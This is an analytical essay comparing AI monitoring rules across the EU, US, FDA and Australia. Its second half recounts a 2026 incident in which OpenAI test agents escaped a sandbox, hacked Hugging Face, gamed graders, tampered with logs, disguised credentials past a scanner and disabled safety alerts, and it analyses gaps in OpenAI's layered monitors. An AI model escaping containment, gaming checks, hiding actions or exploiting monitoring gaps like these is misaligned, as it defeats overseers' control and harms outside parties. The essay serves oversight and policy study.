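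Article 12, in its 2024 text, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. For most systems, the Act doesn't specify what the log must contain, as long as it helps people spot risks and monitor the system. But the log of a remote biometric identification system, such as software that identifies people in a crowd by their faces, must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs led to a match and who verified the results. Article 12 doesn't require anyone to check the logs on a schedule.

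Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and to keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk, they must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities. Since the provider writes the instructions, it largely decides what the deployer has to look for. If the instructions for a recruitment tool mention only error messages, an employer could probably meet its monitoring duty without comparing how the tool scores men and women.

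Providers have the broader duty under Article 72, which requires them to set up a "post-market monitoring system" in proportion to the risks, and to collect and analyse data on how the product performs for as long as it is in use. The Act defines this system as all of a provider's activities to collect and review experience from use, in order to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026). One provider of recruitment tools might compare rejection rates every night, while another reads its complaints twice a year. Both would have a monitoring system, but a regulator would have to decide whether the second was proportionate.

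The 2024 text of the Act required the European Commission to fill in some of this detail by adopting a binding template for monitoring plans, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and removed the Commission's power to do this. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, which is meant to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisations. Providers still need a written plan, but the binding template was the most likely place for EU law to list particular checks. The voluntary template could still become the norm, because providers that follow it will find their choices easier to defend.

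The amendments also postponed Articles 12 and 26, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed purpose and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. The postponement doesn't mention the chapter that contains Article 72. Digital Policy Alert, an online legislation tracker, therefore gives 2 August 2026 as the date Article 72 began to apply to many regulated products (*Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*).

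It is unclear who is bound by this earlier date. Under another amendment, the Act covers a high-risk system sold before the postponed dates only if its design changes significantly after those dates. Article 72 also obliges providers to check their systems against requirements that aren't yet in force.

One amendment could eventually lead to a company being required to run a specific monitor. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, now also supervises many of the AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model. If it investigates one of these providers, the company can offer commitments, which might include running a certain classifier on all traffic. The AI Office can make these commitments binding and impose daily penalties if the company ignores them.

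### The models inside other products

A coding agent usually isn't a high-risk system under the Act, so its operator would have none of these duties. Article 55 may still apply to the developer of the model inside the agent. It covers general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The article sets no interval for these evaluations. Developers must also reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. Article 55 has applied since August 2025.

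The safety chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires developers that sign it to define trigger points for quick evaluations, based on things like elapsed time, computing power, the stage of development or who has access to the model. Developers pick the trigger points themselves, so one could rerun its automated tests every month and another only when it opens the model to a new group of users.

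After release, signatories must gather information about the model's capabilities, tendencies and effects. The code lists methods for them to consider, including user feedback, bug bounties, searches of public forums for signs of misuse, privacy-preserving analysis of logs, and monitoring of hidden chains of thought. Signatories need not adopt all of these methods.

Signatories have less freedom to choose where they monitor. If they sell their own products built on the model, they must monitor the model in those products. A company that develops a model and sells a coding agent built on it must therefore monitor the agent in some way, but a company that pays to use the same model in its own agent does not have to.

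Developers must update their safety report on a model when they have reason to think the report's argument no longer holds. For their most capable models, they must also send the AI Office an update at least every six months. They can skip this update in some cases, such as when the model hasn't changed or when they will release a more capable one within a month. This partly answers Berglund's question about when re-evaluation may stop. But the six-month interval applies to the report, and the code sets no minimum for how often a monitor must run or how much traffic it must examine.

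Signing is voluntary, and the European Union describes codes like this one as having "limited legal effect". But if the Commission considers a code adequate, developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't sign have to show compliance another way.

### US federal agencies

An April 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), M-25-21, requires federal agencies to monitor "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect, for example, people's rights, safety or access to services. OMB lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact unless they document otherwise, such as detecting benefit fraud, forecasting crime and controlling traffic. A coding agent that changes traffic-control software would probably count as high-impact, but one that maintains an agency's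 website probably wouldn't.

For these uses, agencies must conduct "testing and periodic human review", where feasible, to identify problems with performance and security, including possible violations of privacy or civil rights law. Their monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances and changes to the system, its data or its use. OMB doesn't define "feasible" or "periodic". Each agency sets its own reassessment schedule in the impact assessment it writes before deployment. The impact assessment must also provide for reassessment after a significant modification.

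OMB's 2024 memorandum, M-24-10, required a human review at least once a year and after any significant modification. Its successor dropped the yearly minimum, although much of the policy survived the change of administration, as Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes. The article describes the successor's monitoring duty as "continuous performance monitoring", but the memorandum's paragraph on monitoring doesn't use the word "continuous".

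An agency must safely stop using high-impact AI that doesn't meet the minimum practices, unless a waiver applies. This rule is as strict on paper as the shutdown rules for nuclear plants, but less precise about when it applies. A plant's staff know exactly when two broken generators put them outside their licence. An agency that reviews its fraud detector every three years could argue that this meets the requirement for periodic review.

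### Frontier developers in three US states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate developers of "frontier" models, which are trained with more than 10^26 calculations. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the other two take effect in January 2027. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a core template that all three laws share. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the most extensive duties.

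These large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly defined a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of conduct, such as a model helping to create a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

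The laws don't specify which monitors a framework must include, but developers have to comply with whatever they publish, so they have a reason to promise little. If a developer commits in its framework to running a classifier on every request, switching the classifier off can break the law. Unlike nuclear operators with their technical specifications, AI developers write their own list of monitors and can revise it if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

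Large developers must review the framework at least once a year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms this duty for New York. When they deploy a new or substantially modified model, developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. California and Illinois also require them to send officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. The Illinois details come from the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which may differ slightly from the law as signed.

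California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the limit is 24 hours, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

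In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer has enough information to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer with weak monitors will therefore have less to report, and one with no monitors might never learn that a model had evaded its controls. Requiring the framework to explain how the developer identifies incidents reduces this problem, but the developer still decides how thoroughly to look for them.

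From 2028, Illinois will also require large developers to pay for a yearly independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), another law firm's analysis, presents this as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls in detail. An audit should therefore expose a developer that doesn't run a monitor it promised, but it is less likely to help if the developer never promised the monitor.

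Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026). Like the state laws, the accord addresses how a company supervises itself but does not specify which monitors to run.

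### Medical devices that change after clearance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closer to requiring particular checks, because it can approve them one product at a time. A manufacturer that wants to keep updating an AI device can ask the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

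Suppose a company sells software that looks for strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on scans from more hospitals, but require it to test each new version on a fixed set of scans before release. If a version finds fewer than 95% of the strokes in that set, the company can't release it under the plan.

Testing each new version doesn't reveal whether an unchanged version is getting worse, for example because hospitals have bought different scanners. In September 2025 the FDA requested comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The agency asked which metrics and data sources people rely on, what should trigger a closer evaluation, and how they respond when performance declines. The request didn't propose any rules, so it didn't require manufacturers to check for such declines. Manufacturers do have to report deaths and serious injuries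 that their devices may have caused, generally within 30 days, and the FDA can order follow-up studies of certain devices.

### What Australia requires and what it only recommends

Australia has the longest list of compulsory monitoring subjects in any of these regimes. Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 38*, part of the government's AI technical standard, contains 12 criteria that agencies must meet after deployment. They have to test systems periodically, follow the monitoring in their own operating procedures, and monitor ten further subjects:

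- performance and drift
- the health of the system and its infrastructure
- safety
- reliability
- how well people and the system work together
- unintended consequences
- transparency and explainability
- costs
- security
- compliance.

Most of these only name a topic, and agencies can choose how to cover it. The safety criterion is more specific, because it includes monitoring inputs and outputs for abuse, misuse and leaks of sensitive information. Agencies could do this with a classifier or by reviewing logs, and the standard doesn't specify how much they must cover. The criterion on unintended consequences also suggests looking for missing data, such as whether certain groups aren't using the system at all, which transcripts alone can't reveal.

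The Digital Transformation Agency labels 90 of the standard's 148 criteria "required" and 58 "recommended". All 12 criteria in Statement 38 are required, so an agency must monitor safety. But the four criteria on setting up monitoring tools, alerts, reporting and feedback to developers are only recommended, so the agency doesn't have to define what should trigger an alert. Adversarial testing is also only recommended, as is the one criterion that contains the word "continuously", which is about checking that the agency's metrics are correct.

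The Australian standard has stronger requirements for testing the safeguards themselves. Agencies must test safety measures before deployment by deliberately introducing faults, and afterwards must assess how well human oversight and controls are working. This resembles the nuclear rule that requires a test for each limiting condition, although the standard doesn't set how often agencies must repeat their checks.

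### Rules that do require a particular monitor

A few rules are much more specific. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, in its 2024 text, requires at least two people to separately confirm each remote biometric match before a deployer acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities.

New York has a similar rule for AI companions, chatbots that simulate a continuing relationship with their users. Since November 2025, operators of these chatbots have needed a protocol for detecting when users express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves, and for referring those users to crisis services. The law does not specify how reliable the detection must be.

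Both rules address a narrow harm that lawmakers could describe in advance, and lawmakers knew what the response should be. A coding agent can cause damage in many more ways. None of the regimes in the table below would require a private company to run any monitor on a coding agent built on a rented model, unless the company sold or used the agent for a high-risk purpose. Other laws, such as data protection laws, might still require some security monitoring.

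| Regime | Who must monitor | What triggers the duty | Checks or frequencies specified | Left to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and deployers | Selling or using a high-risk system | Automatic logs, which deployers keep for at least six months; two people confirm each remote biometric match | Most monitors, their coverage and their intervals |
| EU Article 55 and Code of Practice | Developers of models with systemic risk; the code binds only signatories | Releasing such a model; under the code, also trigger points that the developer sets | Adversarial testing; under the code, report updates at least every six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Monitoring methods, trigger points and coverage |
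| OMB memorandum M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Using AI as a principal basis for high-impact decisions or actions | Testing and "periodic" human review, where feasible | Which tests to run, and how often |
| California, New York and Illinois | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Training a frontier model; deploying a new one; an incident | Yearly framework review; incident reports within 24 hours to 15 days; yearly audit in Illinois from 2028 | All monitors, though large developers must follow their own frameworks |
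| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Signing the accord | An external auditor; no particular monitor reported | Apparently all monitors and intervals |
| FDA policy on AI devices | Manufacturers | A planned change under an authorised plan; a death or serious injury | The tests in each device's plan | Proposing those tests; most monitoring between changes |
| Australian AI technical standard | Government agencies | Deploying an AI system | Twelve required criteria, including monitoring inputs and outputs for misuse; "periodic" tests | Tools, alerts, coverage and intervals |

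## What do AI developers monitor continuously, and what has escaped it?

The law leaves the choice of monitors mostly to developers, so the public depends on what those companies decide to watch. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex, published several accounts of its monitors in the second half of 2026. It had a pressing reason to do so, because in July its own agents had escaped from a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were involved. Nearly all the evidence on how well OpenAI's monitors work comes from OpenAI itself.

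### Where OpenAI had put its monitors

Before the break-in, OpenAI monitored its customers and staff more closely than some of its experiments. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August 2026 describes classifiers that block customers' dangerous hacking requests before they reach a model. OpenAI also recommends that customers use Codex's "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines any action that needs special permission and, if the action looks risky, blocks it or asks the user to confirm. OpenAI ran reasoning monitors on its own staff's coding agents and long sessions.

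OpenAI's accounts of what it monitored during training don't quite match. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) lists the company's most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which reward a model for succeeding at tasks, among its monitoring priorities. The technical report, published eight days later, described the focus as internal coding "rather than research workloads". By either account, some models were using tools in training and tests without a reasoning monitor.

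OpenAI had put its monitors where it thought the risk was highest, in settings where a capable model had both tools and access to sensitive systems or networks. An agent taking a test in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, seemed to have much less access, but that reasoning fails if the agent can get out of the sandbox.

### Monitoring a sequence of actions

OpenAI already had evidence that its models could get out of sandboxes. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work for very long periods. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up in this situation, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the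 results on GitHub.

In another case, a scanner stopped the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. The model openly wrote that this was the purpose, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. A monitor that judged each step separately could have approved them all.

OpenAI paused staff's access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the agent seems to be getting around a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. False alarms therefore cause little disruption, but the decision is left to the person who most wants the task finished and who may know little about the system the agent is trying to enter.

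To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, but OpenAI gave no catch rate. It judged all the misses low severity. One missed command would have tried to stop every program the model had permission to stop, and it did no harm only because it timed out before it ran. Operators that grade misses by their outcome will underrate the severity of misses like this one.

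OpenAI restored limited access and, on 20 July, reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. That day, its security staff found evidence that agents in separate tests had attacked Hugging Face.

### How a test became a break-in

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI switched off its usual hacking classifiers because they would have kept the test from measuring what the models could do. Most of the agents' activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers could already use a version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

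The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Agents looked for the answers elsewhere. They left messages for one another on a shared server meant to supply them with software, and exploited flaws in the server to reach the internet. Several worked out that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. Between 11 and 13 July, they used accidentally exposed login credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its servers and copy four private code repositories.

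OpenAI allowed METR, which measures AI capabilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, to investigate the agents' behaviour at its offices for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt wrote in a summary that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheats. Some tried to tamper with logs.

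OpenAI also found attempts to alter message logs, but none that changed the records its graders and monitors saw. Log tampering matters for any rule about log review because a reviewer can't see entries that an agent has deleted.

### Which monitors were running

OpenAI acknowledged in October that it had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running on these evaluations, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. The hacking classifiers were off, and the agents weren't using auto-review. OpenAI still restricted outgoing network traffic and had ordinary security alarms on its computers, and those alarms went off more than once.

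| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, approximately | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Senior incident staff still didn't grasp the board's significance in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool detected an agent scanning OpenAI's research network | Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
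| 5 July | The shared server had failed after heavy use by agents | Staff found signs of a serious break-in, rebuilt the server and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual account activity at OpenAI | OpenAI connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and began shutting the agents out |

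The final alert came more than eight days after Hugging Face's servers first leaked confidential information to the agents, and it was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI describes those attacks as separate from the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Without them, OpenAI might have had to learn of its part in the break-in from Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the name of OpenAI's server.

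Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act as well as to notice. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitor detected suspicious activity. Staff traced it to the right test and the right message board, but decided that what they had found wasn't bad enough to stop the test. A rule that only required OpenAI to monitor its evaluations would have changed little that day, but a shutdown deadline set in advance, like those at nuclear plants, would have spared staff that decision.

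Acting on an alert also took time. More than two and a half hours after the alert on 19 July, agents were still reading secrets from OpenAI's systems. They obtained 956 secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors.

Most monitoring duties in EU and US rules begin when a company sells a system or puts it to use, so they probably wouldn't have covered tests of an unreleased research model. Yet the model harmed another company, just as a customer's agent could have.

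### What the records already contained

OpenAI later searched millions of records of its models' training and tests. The models' written reasoning showed that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the research model. In one of those runs, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also became more common. Unauthorised communication between agents stayed fairly flat overall, but its more serious forms, such as sharing restricted data, rose sharply.

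Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original and copied it. The grader gave it full credit, which made similar tricks more likely later. A reasoning monitor could have alerted staff to the trend in time to correct the training, but OpenAI found it only in retrospect.

The records also suggest that an operator that can't examine everything could concentrate on agents that have been stuck for a long time, instead of sampling every task at the same rate. Unsolved tasks made up only 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, and agents became more likely to use the board the longer they reasoned. The operator would still need some random sampling, because the next problem may begin with an easy task.

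### What OpenAI monitors now

OpenAI expanded its monitoring in stages after July. The table uses the company's own descriptions, including those in its 18 November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) and in news reports on an October post about the monitoring system.

| Setting | Before the break-in | By November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' use | Hacking classifiers; auto-review in Codex | Monitors in "most" settings for frontier models |
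| Staff's use | Reasoning monitors on coding agents and long sessions | All use of frontier models with tools, and all Codex traffic |
| Reinforcement learning | Monitors on some runs | Every run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship; most work with models above GPT-5.5 Thinking |
| Evaluations | Security alarms, but no misalignment monitors on the runs that attacked Hugging Face | The same coverage as reinforcement learning |

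OpenAI's commitments for less capable models are looser than they first appeared. On 18 August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if a model was at least as capable as Sol. Eight days later, covering every workload with tools was a "goal". In October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the company covered "most workloads" for models above GPT-5.5 Thinking. The three statements may be based on different counts. "Most" could mean 60% or 99%, and the July agents were in the kind of run that monitoring had not covered.

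NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes the system's four layers. Probes first check the model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. A second model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions. If it finds something worrying, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence. Diario TI explains that, for sensitive work, a final automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records to determine whether to alert a person.

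The layers save money and spare staff from most false alarms, but a problem that one layer misses generally never reaches the next, because each layer passes on only the activity it flags. If each of the first three layers passed on 90% of the real problems it received, about 73% would reach the fourth. OpenAI partly corrects for this by also sending the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes in the first didn't flag. If the probes never flagged some kind of misbehaviour, it would have to happen 14 times before there was an even chance that the second layer had received at least one instance.

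### Is this monitoring continuous?

The probes are strictly continuous because they examine every token (a word or part of a word) that a model produces. But NDTV Profit reports that advanced reinforcement learning runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the second layer. That layer checks an agent's work only at the end of each turn and when the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. The long-running model took only an hour to find its way out of a sandbox, and a persistent agent might do a great deal in one turn before either check runs.

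OpenAI is moving towards running these checks at least every 30 minutes. This would combine an event with a time limit, like the chemical plant's valve test.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a monitor finding something. For the most serious alerts, it pages safety, security and research staff at any hour. They then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff used the opposite default on 27 June, when they let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it.

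With checks every half hour, an agent could therefore act for about 90 minutes before anyone had to stop it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the November post, describes a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control is built into the computing system that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch. A faster switch can't shorten the time needed to find and judge the problem, which would take up most of the 90 minutes.

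Ninety minutes would have been fast enough in early July, because the agents had internet access for about three days before Hugging Face's servers first leaked information. It would have been far too slow at the last step, when the agents uploaded a malicious file at 04:35 on 11 July and had confidential settings from Hugging Face by 04:38. Only a safeguard that blocked the upload, or had already cut off the agents' internet access, could have prevented that.

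The system has since faced at least one real escape. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in its network restrictions and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI says its monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. One case can't establish a catch rate, especially since nobody might know about an escape the monitors missed. But it is better evidence than a replay, because OpenAI hadn't studied the incident before the monitors had to detect it.

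### What the monitoring costs and how accurate it is

OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely by workload. A training run that used $1 million of such computing would need about $200,000 more for its monitors. This excludes the time people spend answering alerts and the cost of pausing work. An operator cutting coverage to save money would probably start with the runs it thought were safe, as OpenAI had done before July.

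OpenAI's evidence on accuracy comes mostly from applying safeguards to the Hugging Face records after the fact. It found that:

- its customer classifiers would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe
- auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record that OpenAI tested
- with the instructions and software that Codex normally uses, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test could fall to less than 1% of its usual level.

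The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because ExploitGym requires models to exploit security flaws, and a misuse classifier ought to flag an agent that is only doing the test as intended. The classifier wouldn't necessarily distinguish that agent from one attacking Hugging Face. Evaluations of dangerous abilities need a monitor that checks whether the agent has permission for its actions, and auto-review comes closer to that. The third result concerns prevention rather than detection. OpenAI describes the experiments behind both this result and the auto-review finding as preliminary.

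In October OpenAI reported that, in a fuller replay, its current monitors would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have let staff interrupt the agents "well before our models were able to access external services", according to The Tribune. Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a check of the replay.

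The claim about external services is hard to reconcile with the timeline in the August report. After OpenAI rebuilt the shared server, agents reached the internet about 76 hours before the first leak from Hugging Face. If "more than 30 hours" means close to 30, the escape in the replay must have been a later event. By then, according to the timeline, agents had run commands inside an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and stored files in someone's account at a different service. The alert could still have protected Hugging Face, but perhaps not the Modal customer or the owner of that account.

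Replaying a well-known incident also makes a monitor look better than it is if its designers have studied that incident. OpenAI acknowledges that hindsight helped it get better at recognising the behaviour that occurred in July. For a fair estimate, a regulator would need to test the monitor on incidents its designers hadn't seen, and to measure its false-alarm rate as well as its catch rate. OpenAI deliberately started its monitor for long-running agents on cautious settings, and has been adjusting it to interrupt users less often without weakening it.

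### When a model doesn't write down its plans

OpenAI found that the models in July were "highly explicit" in their written reasoning about trying to deceive the scoring software, which would have been easy for reasoning monitors to detect. It saw little evidence that the models were trying to fool human reviewers.

Future models may not write out their reasoning as openly. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. OpenAI measures monitorability during training and before deployment. This is sensible because a reasoning monitor can become less effective without anyone changing it. If a new model writes down less of what it is doing, the monitor will raise fewer alarms, and the operator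 could mistake that for better behaviour.

Training could cause this problem. If a developer penalises a model whenever it mentions cheating in its reasoning, the model may learn to stop cheating or only to stop mentioning it. The developer needs another way to tell which happened, such as examining the model's actions or giving it tasks where cheating leaves a trace.

Other monitors track agents' actions. Contacting a forbidden address produces network traffic whatever the agent writes in its reasoning, and the alert of 19 July came from a tool that watched account activity. But that alert came only after agents had extensive access, so an operator still needs the earlier warning that monitoring reasoning can provide.

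The different monitors also have to run where the agents can't alter them. In October OpenAI disclosed that agents working on two internal coding tasks had weakened and switched off alerts from a system meant to flag misbehaviour, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026). OpenAI had no satisfactory explanation and was assessing whether its models had a wider tendency to avoid monitoring. If they do, running several monitors on systems the same agent can edit would give little extra protection. Regular test alerts, sent from a system the agent can't control, would at least show when a monitor had stopped sending alerts.

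### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any developer continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this ideal an "aspirational north star". It doubts that AI safety cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

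Monitoring would be one of three technical parts of the argument, alongside training the model to behave well and containing it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, gives the details. A developer would need monitors that catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, and a deadline for answering priority alerts. If nobody acknowledged an alert in time, training would pause automatically. The developer would also have to keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity.

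Another employee would look for weaknesses in the argument and write a "dissent report", and the training team would have to reply. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would then review the case, and any one of them could veto the run. If someone later found a problem that undermined the argument, such as a new security flaw, the company would have to be ready to pause every run that relied on the argument.

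These proposed guidelines would have helped with two of the failures in July. OpenAI would have had to explain in a safety case why the ExploitGym runs needed no misalignment monitor, and the discovery on 5 July that agents had broken into a shared server would have undermined any argument that the sandbox could contain them. OpenAI would then have had grounds to keep its tests paused until it had a new argument, instead of resuming them two days later. However, the guidelines are for training runs, so they would need to cover evaluations explicitly. The reviewers would also all work for the company that wanted to train the model, although internal oversight bodies could see the safety case and auditors could check it.

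The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the proposal might not be enough but would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. By November OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. On 1 December an AI-assisted summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), described a further proposal that developers agree on limits none would cross without showing adequate safeguards. OpenAI wants the first shared check to be how well people can monitor a model, but it hasn't settled the threshold or how a developer would prove its model had passed.

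## Which criteria should decide for a deployed AI system?

Under OpenAI's proposals, each developer would argue for its own choice of monitors. A regulator that wanted to require every operator to run certain monitors would need criteria for choosing them, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for its technical specifications. The AI laws and policies described earlier don't give any, but older industries and recent proposals for AI suggest five.

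Three of the criteria are reasons to require a check: the operator's safety case depends on it, it could reveal a serious failure that nobody would otherwise notice, or incidents or risk analysis suggest that it matters. How quickly harm could happen determines whether the check must run continuously. Someone must also be able to act on the result in time to prevent harm.

### The safety case depends on the check

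Suppose an operator argues that its coding agent is safe because a monitor blocks destructive commands. If the monitor stops working, the argument fails, even if the agent hasn't yet done any damage. Most of a nuclear plant's limiting conditions rest on the same reasoning. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, describes a similar practice for AI in safety-critical industries, where monitoring results can trigger new evaluations and updates to the safety case.

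*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that an AI safety case state what should trigger a re-evaluation, how data from operation will feed back into the case, and when the case stops being valid. The six outside reviewers warn that otherwise even a good safety case "degrades silently". They each spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). DeepMind had limited its argument to the model's immediate successors within four months, but hadn't tied that limit to anything measurable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already listed when and how to update a safety case as an open research question.

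The obvious weakness is that operators write their own safety cases, so they could avoid a compulsory monitor by leaving it out. Some dependencies are also easy to overlook. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point for acknowledging in its framework that safety cases rest on assumptions but not spelling them out. Automated monitoring might depend, for example, on the model's written reasoning being faithful and on the monitor and the model not colluding. Regulators could require operators to list the assumptions in each safety case and name a check for each one. That would expose many omissions, though it wouldn't help with operators that have no safety case.

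### Nobody would otherwise notice the failure

Kaffes warns in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that an agent's mistake can take hours or days to notice. A coding agent might fix a bug but leave a customer's password in a public repository. The fix works, so the customer has no reason to look for a problem. As in aviation, this criterion should cover only hidden failures that could cause serious harm. Otherwise, it would also cover trivial errors, such as misspelt comments in the code.

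Monitors can fail unnoticed too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots, lists several ways this can happen, including gaps in coverage, out-of-date information and wrongly set thresholds. Any rule that requires a monitor therefore needs to require testing it as well, as it would in a nuclear plant.

People can't list failures they haven't thought of. Srikumar, in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, argues that constraints on agents assume people can predict failures, and that monitoring exists for the ones they can't predict. Operators can partly address this by listing harmful outcomes instead of causes. For example, a monitor on outgoing data could catch many leaks of passwords to public websites, even if nobody had predicted how the agent would make the mistake.

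### The harm could be over before the next check

Checks for harm that can happen within minutes need to run continuously. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the company over $460 million. An hourly check could have missed the whole episode.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies and researchers, proposed in September 2025 that the need for real-time detection should depend on the stakes of an agent's actions, whether people can reverse them, and what the agent's design allows it to do.

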